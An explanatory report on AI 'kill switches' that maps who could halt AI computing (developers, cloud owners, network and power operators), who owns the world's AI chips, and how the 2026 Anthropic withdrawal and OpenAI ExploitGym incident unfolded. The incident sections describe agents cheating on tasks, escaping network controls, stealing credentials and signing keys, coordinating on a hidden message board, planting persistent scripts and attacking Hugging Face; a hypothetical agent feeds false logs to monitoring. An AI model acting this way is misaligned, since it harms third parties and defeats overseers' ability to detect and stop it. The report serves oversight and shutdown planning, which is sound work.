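# Who could halt AI computing in an emergency, and how: cloud, power, network and chip controls

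## What has to be stopped, and where it can be stopped

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised computers in data centers, and people and other programs reach them over the internet. In an emergency, the developer can withdraw the model, a cloud company can suspend the account that rents the machines, and someone with access to the building can disconnect its network or its power. Engineers have also proposed chips that would stop on command. This report calls each of these a lever, meaning a way for a person or organisation to stop or isolate a running AI system. Newspapers and legislators tend to call all of them "kill switches".

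The idea of an AI kill switch predates 2026, but it gained support that year after several incidents involving AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that during cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got past controls that should have kept them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed a kill-switch requirement about two years earlier, told a panel of experts to study one. The Indian Express (2026) also describes a stalled federal bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems off. According to DW, Representative Ted Lieu, who backs such legislation, has in mind a series of technical steps by which a company would disable or throttle its own processes, rather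 than a physical switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would trigger a shutdown and what it would shut off. The answer to the second question depends on what a running system consists of.

### The parts of a running system

Training a model produces a large file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has this file and suitable machines can run the model. To run, the weights must be loaded into the memory of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do the parallel arithmetic AI models need. Serving software then runs each request through the model and returns the output. A provider with many customers runs many copies of the same weights, so stopping "the model" usually means stopping many separate processes, each of which can continue without the others.

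An agent also needs tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning workflow, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task. Programmers call the software that connects all this to the model a harness. A harness that loses access to one company's model can connect to another's. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen estimates that a harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code, which can sit anywhere on the internet, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong, because a harness does nothing without a model. His conclusion holds only as long as some provider keeps answering the harness's requests.

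The harness and the model are often in different places, one on a customer's server and the other in a provider's data center. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advised in guidance of August 2026 that emergency controls may have to cut the link between an agent and the machines running its model, because ending the agent's own process may not be enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency wants organisations to keep agent execution, supporting infrastructure and the inference service apart where they can. This separation gives an operator a definite connection to cut, but cutting it does not undo what the agent has already sent. If an agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, the payment may still be processed after the agent is stopped, as Gulf News points out.

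AI computing can also be stopped through accounts and credentials. Somebody rents the machines under a billing account, and agents prove their identity to other services with secret keys or tokens, which are strings of characters that work much like passwords. Revoking a key locks the agent out of whatever the key opened, though not always at once. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up and then rely on the stored answer. The agency is concerned about intruders, but the same flaw would weaken an emergency revocation, because a service that doesn't check again would keep accepting the revoked key.

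All of this needs network links, electricity and cooling. A large data center holds tens of thousands of computers that run around the clock and need constant cooling. Gianluca Guidi and other researchers at Harvard examined 403 of the largest American sites and found that they used 82 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025, about 1.8% of US electricity. According to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*, the country now has more than twice as many large sites. There is no single off switch, and The Indian Express notes that these buildings have backup systems to keep the work running during an outage.

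### Training and inference

Training creates a model's weights, and inference uses the finished weights to produce outputs. When someone types a question into a chatbot, inference produces the answer. The difference matters for a shutdown because training and inference need very different amounts of hardware.

Training a leading model requires a huge number of accelerators that constantly exchange results as they adjust the same set of weights. That calls for sites on the scale of the Stargate facility in Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, according to the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday in Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). Running a trained model, known as inference, takes only enough accelerators to hold one copy's weights and do its arithmetic, and separate copies don't need to communicate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's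 Climate Solutions Lab (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a dangerous system could therefore run at many more places than could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and harder to spot.

So a government that knows every large training site in its territory may still not know where a given model is running. An emergency is also more likely to concern inference, since a system has to be running before it can do harm. But inference also happens during development. The models in the July incident were research models being tested with reduced safeguards, not products on sale.

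For now, nearly all AI runs in data centers that belong to someone other than the user, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, so the provider can stop it by disconnecting the user or closing the data center. A model on a customer's own device is harder to stop, because the shutdown command has to reach the device from outside and works only if the owner has not disabled the mechanism that carries it out.

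### The Brown ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs, and for each they name who would act and what could go wrong.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has keys or accounts that no human knows about |
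| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties control the paths, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
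| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computing outside US jurisdiction |

A deployer is a firm that uses a developer's model, often in its own product. A transit provider sells other networks a connection to the rest of the internet. An internet exchange is a site where networks pass traffic directly to each other. A colocation operator rents customers space, power and cooling for their own machines.

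Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response, and the white paper's main finding is that American officials could not lawfully carry it out quickly. The rungs are not ordered by strength. Against a single building, a cooperative data center operator on rung 4 can do more than the government and the utility together on rung 6, because the operator can turn off both the servers and the generators, while the utility controls only the supply from outside.

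In the white paper's analysis, grid disconnection becomes relevant only when more precise responses have failed, which can happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is operating autonomously. The system's credentials and monitoring may have been turned against the people who rely on them. Finally, people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order, so it would be a mistake to treat the combination as mere bad luck. Their argument is about what an adversary would try, and the AI behaviour they cite in support covers only the two most basic steps: signs from testing that agents may be able to get round monitoring, and cases in which agents acquired and used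 credentials without their operators' knowledge. Researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### The CSET scheme

Two weeks after the Brown paper, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), which sets out a scheme with no fixed order. It starts from the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and describes any AI equivalent by its intervention level, intervention owner and intervention action. The level is the layer at which the switch acts, from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which a system affects the digital world.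 The owner is whoever has technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. The action is what the owner does.

Each level offers both narrow and broad actions. At the network level, an owner can block one IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) or cut the connections among many addresses. At the infrastructure level, an owner can disconnect anything from one chip to a whole data center.

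Both schemes separate the party that operates a lever from the company that made the model, and under both, only a serious incident justifies wider disruption. Both also make action depend on information. Detection is the bottom rung of the Brown ladder, while Feldgoise and colleagues want anyone issuing an order to know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

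The Brown ladder ranks disruption by the kind of action, so anything done to the electricity supply is a last resort, whereas in the CSET scheme disruption depends on how much an owner cuts at any given level. The CSET scheme fits the engineering better, because cutting power to one chip disrupts far fewer people than withdrawing a popular model from all its customers, even though power is three rungs above the model on the Brown ladder. But the Brown ladder is a reasonable guide for a government acting from outside, because a utility cannot switch off a single chip in somebody else's building.

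### Reach, speed, precision and holder

Four measures make such different levers comparable.

Reach is how much computing a lever covers. It can be one accelerator, one building, or every machine a developer uses to serve a model.

Speed is the time from the decision to stop a system until it stops. Most of that time may be spent on non-technical steps. A command to a server takes effect almost immediately, but a court order against an unwilling operator takes time to obtain.

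A halt is imprecise if it stops more than its target. Earlier in 2026 the US government used an export control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Mythos and Fable. Mondaq reports that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone because it could not separate American users from the rest.

The holder is the firm or public body that can physically or technically operate the lever, regardless of who has the legal right to order its use. CSET calls this the "intervention owner." In the export control case, the government had the legal power and Anthropic was the holder. A government that holds no lever depends on the holder obeying its order, or on a court being able to compel the holder.

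### Three cases

How well any control works in a given incident depends on whether anyone knows which machines the system is running on and whether the owner of those machines will help.

The easiest system to stop is one that runs on known machines and has a cooperative owner. *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that stopping a system in a single building or data center "could be trivially easy". The owner can stop the serving software, revoke the keys or cut the power. Someone must still notice the problem in time and check that no connected service is carrying out earlier instructions.

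A shutdown is harder when the machines are known but their owner will not or cannot act. An owner might refuse for commercial reasons alone. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their own revenue. Colgan and colleagues give a less obvious, hypothetical example. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments. The firm's monitoring does not detect this because the agent has been supplying it with false logs. The developer of the original model cannot help either, because its license gave it no operational control over the adapted agent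 or the hardware.

No one in this scenario is being defiant. The firm does not know about the danger, and the developer has no means of stopping it. The company that runs the building can, and if it will not act voluntarily, a court order is the realistic route, according to the white paper. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate danger because officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a civilizational emergency. Their example is invented, but its contractual arrangements are not unusual.

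The hardest case is a system spread over unknown machines, because a control that works at one site won't stop a system that is also running elsewhere. The British government made a similar argument when it rejected calls for a statutory kill switch. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC it "cannot simply turn AI off", because closing a model or some infrastructure at home would not prevent others from hosting the same model elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a domestic switch alone, but a weaker argument against having one, since it could still stop a system that runs only on British machines.

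Colgan and colleagues largely set this case aside, and concede that cutting power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The remaining options are much broader measures, up to shutting down the internet, and the slower work of finding the machines one site at a time. Some of that work could be done before an emergency. As one preparation for an international halt, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes criteria, based on computing capacity, for deciding which data centers need monitoring. A capacity threshold would easily cover the large training sites, but smaller sites that are enough for inference could fall below it. Lowering the threshold to include them would also bring in many data centers that have nothing to do with the danger.

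## Where AI computing is located and who owns it

Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The figure is an estimate, because chip buyers rarely disclose what they buy. Researchers use chip makers' sales to work out who owns the AI chips, and satellite images and building permits to work out where they are. Neither method shows whose model is running on a given machine, which someone trying to stop that model would often need to know.

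### Counting chips by owner

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its count of who owns AI computing starts with chip sales. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's accelerators, has said several times that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and Epoch attributes all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips sold through 2025 to Amazon.

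Because these chips differ in computing speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia GPU. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch warns that the conversion works best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Chips also differ in memory and software, so a company's share of the world's inference capacity could be somewhat higher or lower than its share of H100 equivalents.

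Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center fleets, held a 71% share, up from 63% at the start of 2024. In an earlier edition of the estimate, Epoch AI put their share at about two-thirds, so the exact percentage is less certain than the finding that they hold most AI compute.

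Epoch's count covers only data center chips, so it excludes gaming GPUs and the computers in Tesla's cars. It also excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. When several investors own a data center together, Epoch usually assigns the whole site to the technology company. Chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's, which is the right rule for an emergency halt because Microsoft can turn the machines off whether or not OpenAI agrees.

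The biggest gap in Epoch's data is the category "Other", which includes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power and has no full breakdown. Neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators, may own most of it. The rest belongs to research laboratories, businesses that buy their own machines, and projects that governments outside the United States promote to build national capacity.

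### Counting by country

A country's share of AI computing depends on whether one counts the machines on its territory or the machines its companies own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts by location. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. China's share had been about 40% in early 2022, but the researchers are unsure whether that peak was real or resulted from the dataset's low coverage.

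Companies headquartered in the United States owned at least 78% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This figure counts the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave (the largest neocloud) and Elon Musk's xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX and which Epoch AI now calls SpaceXAI. The true share is higher because some of the owners it leaves out are also American. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

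The gap between 15% and 5% exists partly because the figures are from different dates and China's share has been falling. Foreign-owned machines in China probably do not explain it, since Epoch knows of no American hyperscaler that runs AI chips there. Smuggling may explain more of the gap. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, and it leaves them out of the 5%. The world total already includes those chips, because Nvidia sold them to somebody, so reassigning them to China would raise its share to between 6.5% and 13%. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, which ownership figures don't capture.

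Epoch AI also keeps a database of individual sites, which in November 2026 covered 99 AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Texas had 15 of them, and Ohio and Virginia had seven each. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, could draw 1,246 megawatts for its computers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The five largest sites are all in the United States and together have about 28% of the capacity that Epoch has mapped.

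Epoch AI's researchers find these sites by looking for cooling equipment on or around the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and by searching local permit records. This method misses some sites. Amazon's standard data center, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch's *Methodology* estimates that the site database covers 45% of the world's installed AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The missing part probably includes many sites under 100 megawatts. Because the database consists mostly of American sites, it also can't be used to work out what share of the world's AI computing each country hosts.

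### The general cloud market

Figures for the whole cloud industry are easier to find, but most of the servers they cover store files, run websites and process business data, and have no accelerators. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 58% of the capacity in hyperscale data centers, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, which covers 21 large cloud and internet companies. The same three companies own a similar share of AI computing, 55%, according to Epoch's figures.

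The resemblance is misleading because Synergy's percentage covers only hyperscale operators' data centers. Those operators account for 48% of data center capacity worldwide, according to another Synergy study cited in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). Multiplying the two percentages gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google about 28% of all data center capacity. The two Synergy figures may be some months apart, but the difference is large enough that AI computing is clearly more concentrated than computing in general.

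Companies also rank differently in AI computing than in hyperscale capacity. Synergy places Alibaba and Tencent above Oracle in hyperscale capacity, but all Chinese companies together own about as much AI computing as Oracle. A ranking by cloud revenue would leave out Meta, which owns about 11% of the world's AI computing but has no cloud business.

AI computing is also distributed differently from general cloud computing geographically. Northern Virginia has nearly 12% of the world's hyperscale capacity, more than any other market, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. But Epoch lists about twice as many large AI sites in Texas as in Virginia. A government that used the general cloud market as a guide to AI would therefore look in the wrong places and overlook some of the largest owners.

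### Several companies behind one machine

A data center building, the chips inside it and the models running on them can all belong to different companies. One company may own the building and lease it to another, which installs accelerators and rents them out. A reseller may rent some of those accelerators and offer them to its own customers, as Microsoft does with computing it gets from neoclouds. A developer then loads its model onto the machines and sells access to it. Leased buildings are common even among the largest companies. Synergy found that hyperscale operators have only 60% of their capacity in data centers that they built and own.

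The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how the layers divide up in practice.

| Layer | Company at Abilene | What it would normally control |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Crusoe, a data center developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl, which own or co-own the site | Entry to the site, power and cooling |
| Accelerators | Oracle, which reportedly buys all of them | The machines themselves |
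| Cloud service | Oracle | The customer's account and access to the machines |
| Model | OpenAI, which rents the computing and has no known stake in the site | The weights and the software that serves them |

Epoch mentions no reseller between Oracle and OpenAI. The site shares the name Stargate with a joint venture announced in January 2025, but to Epoch's knowledge that venture has no stake in Abilene, and by early 2026 it appeared largely defunct. A shutdown order sent to "Stargate" might therefore reach nobody with access to the machines. Epoch's site database lists Oracle as the owner, but Oracle owns the chips, not the buildings.

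Colossus 1 in Memphis has fewer layers, because xAI both owns and operates the data center. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. A government record listing xAI's Grok as the model running at Colossus 1 would soon have been out of date, and Epoch says that agreements about who uses a data center are often secret.

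A single developer can also rent computing from many companies. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and it has also signed agreements with Google and Amazon. Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models on their own machines. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but, according to Epoch, has no operational control over that computing. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, reports that Amazon now offers OpenAI's models too, and that Microsoft offers Anthropic's Claude. So stopping a popular model everywhere may require several cloud companies to act, even if its developer wants it stopped.

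### How many owners make up half

Assuming every owner could switch off its own chips, we can use Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 to calculate how many would have to do so to halt half of the world's known AI computing. The totals for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from Network World, which took them from Epoch's chart, and the others come directly from Epoch. The percentages are shares of 20 million H100 equivalents.

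| Owner | H100 equivalents | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | 42% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% | 55% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% | 66% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | 4% | 75% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% | 78% |

The top three companies together own more than 50% of AI computing. The largest figure in this calculation is Epoch's estimate of Google's TPUs, which is almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. If Google had only 3.1 million and the other figures were unchanged, the top three would still own about 53%.

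Reaching 80% probably takes around ten companies, though nobody can name them all with confidence. The seven companies in the table hold 78%, and the owners after them are much smaller. Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100 equivalents of training capacity in 2025, would add less than one percentage point. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 together would add at most about four points. Chinese companies as a group could supply the missing share, but Epoch does not break down their total by company.

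Google also has something close to a veto, because it owns a quarter of the total. Without Google, the next five companies on the list would all have to act to reach 50%, and they would barely do so. No combination of the others could reach 80%.

These numbers are already old, since Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. By November 2026 Colossus 2 alone had nearly 1.5 million H100 equivalents, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its computing, has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs. Epoch interprets a statement by the supplier, Broadcom, as a target of one gigawatt for 2026, which is about 600,000 chips or roughly 1.4 million H100 equivalents. The order of the companies below the top four has probably changed, and the number needed to reach 80% may have changed too.

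Halting half of the world's AI computing would also not necessarily halt half of its most capable AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents of computing at the end of 2025. That is somewhat under 40% of the 16 million that were probably running. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing the posts and advertisements that Meta shows its users. Halting whole companies' computing would stop all of this work along with the dangerous system.

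### The remaining fifth

If 80% of the world's AI computing stopped, the remaining fifth would be about 4 million H100 equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI used for all its research, training and products at the end of 2025. This remaining capacity might not matter much if the aim were to prevent the training of a new leading model, since chips scattered among dozens of owners are a poor substitute for one very large site.

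Inference is different because each copy of a model can run alone. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. On Epoch's figures, each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a rack is equivalent to about 180. If one copy of a model filled a whole rack, the remaining fifth could run about 22,000 copies. If each copy needed ten racks, it could still run more than 2,000. A real model could need quite a different number of racks, but the remaining fifth would still matter unless that number were far higher.

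Small sites matter for the same reason. Abilene has about 860 H100 equivalents per megawatt that its computing equipment can draw. At that density, a 10-megawatt building could run nearly 50 copies at one rack each, and it is well below the size at which Epoch expects to find most sites. Buyers of smuggled chips also have good reason to stay hidden, and even Epoch's low estimate of those chips, 300,000 H100 equivalents, would be enough for more than 1,600 copies.

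A model can run only on computers that have access to its weights. If a developer keeps its weights secret and shares them only with a few cloud companies, the developer and those companies would have to act, and the number of owners needed for 80% does not matter. A complete list of the places that hold the weights would then be more useful than any ranking of chip owners. The remaining capacity becomes important once someone has stolen the weights, the developer has published them, or the system has copied itself elsewhere. Epoch names published models among the likely current users of the computing that the leading laboratories do not use.

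## How a developer withdraws its own model

A developer that runs its own model can stop it without asking anyone, because it controls both the stored weights and the software that answers requests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commercial model from all its customers within hours of a government order. That same summer, OpenAI began to halt a group of agents about five and a half hours after an alarm, but it had let similar agents continue after another alarm three weeks earlier.

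### What a developer can switch off

The narrowest action is to revoke one customer's key, which the customer's program sends with each request to a hosted model. This doesn't affect other customers. To withdraw the model from everyone, the developer sets its servers to reject requests for that model or pass them to a different one. The accelerators may still hold the weights, so the developer can quickly restore the service after a false alarm.

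Models under development don't go through the public service, so to stop them the developer has to halt jobs on its own machines, such as training runs and tests. It also has to end the agents' sessions. An agent usually runs commands in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from other systems, and programs it starts there can keep running after the model has stopped. Some companies sell similar controls to firms that deploy agents. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account.

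The most thorough step is to unload the weights from the accelerators' memory and lock the stored files, so that nobody restarts the model by mistake. To do this, the developer has to find every copy, including checkpoints (versions saved during training) and other models built from the same weights.

### What keeps running

None of these actions affects a copy on someone else's machines. If a developer has licensed its model to another company, it can demand that the company stop using the model, but it relies on the company to comply. If the developer has published the model's weights (called open weights), it can take down the download page, but it can't disable copies already downloaded because they don't depend on its keys or servers.

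An agent can also leave behind programs and credentials that still work after it is shut down. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a script that an agent installed on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The script checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Ending the agent's session would not have removed the script, and another agent with the right credentials could have continued to use it.

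The other example involves Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's own network. On July 13, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the stolen key in a readable part of the store and used it to create new administrator credentials. Revoking the old credentials could not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key could make more. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems.

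### The order of June 12

The Anthropic case began with an export control order that applied only to foreign nationals. The table is based on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners |
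| June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order and then disables both models for all customers |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

Claude's landing page listed one of the models as unavailable within hours of the letter arriving, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The controls lasted 18 days, and most customers got Fable 5 back the day after they ended. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms was to follow separately.

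Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A developer can easily separate customers by account, but an account doesn't normally show its user's citizenship.

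The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), drawing on an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports the government's position that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the jailbreak it knew of amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It complied, but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases of leading models.

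Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If those tests are right, the shutdown removed very little of the capability that worried the government, because the other models stayed in service.

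Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

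It is also unclear whether the government had the legal power it used. Small Wars Journal notes that the law is unsettled on whether giving someone remote access to a model counts as an export. Anthropic obeyed anyway, so the case shows that a willing developer can withdraw a model in an evening, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer refused.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

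No government was involved in stopping OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI didn't at first know there was anything to stop. In July, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Some agents had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI research nonprofit METR. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

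The times below are in UTC. The times for July 12 and for the July 13 lockout come from Wijk and colleagues, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports suspicious network activity. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
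| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent internal data, including credentials |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
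| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reports unusual activity around Artifactory |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running |
| July 23 | OpenAI has shut down all known workloads of the research model's family and locked the weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model and models derived from it |
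| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down a checkpoint that it had missed |

OpenAI took much longer to recognize the danger than to begin switching the agents off. It lists no alert during the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alarm, which concerned OpenAI's own systems, came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. OpenAI learned of its involvement almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) singles out this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

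"Detection" is a slightly misleading name for the slow step, though, because the monitoring tool worked on June 27, two weeks before the attack. The responders understood that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they wrongly let the run continue. More than a week later, OpenAI's leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) correctly identifies the problem as one of incident response.

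Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI took strong action on July 5 but resumed testing two days later, and the agents soon found another way out. Halting one run also would not have changed what the research model had already learned. OpenAI had trained it while agents could use the earlier message board, and says this training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

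Switching off wasn't especially fast either. Between the alarm at 12:03 on July 19 and the first halts at 17:37, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. They also gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI then took four days to shut down the rest of the model family and another six to find the missed checkpoint. In August it was still developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company.

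Nobody has established what caused the sudden stop on July 12, but Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed the agents. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an AI classifier had rated as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Other agents continued the attack because they still had the stolen credentials and the notes on the message board. Within a day, they had entered Hugging Face's private network and downloaded source code.

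These conclusions about OpenAI's response rest on the company's own account, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how OpenAI handled the incident.

OpenAI's customers noticed nothing, since only a small number of employees used the research model. The company did not withdraw the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents using that model had taken part. It argues that its products have safeguards the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its coding product could cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%. If that result holds up, a developer can sometimes stop running a model in a dangerous way without withdrawing the model.

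### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI expanded a system of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

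In June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders who are unsure must pause the run. Even if both steps had taken the full 30 minutes on July 19, the pause would have come by 13:03, before the agents began reading secrets at 14:43.

But the rule might not have helped on June 27. The responders had an explanation for the alert that satisfied them, so they might well have recorded a false alarm. Much depends on whether "false alarm" means that the activity didn't happen or that it seemed harmless.

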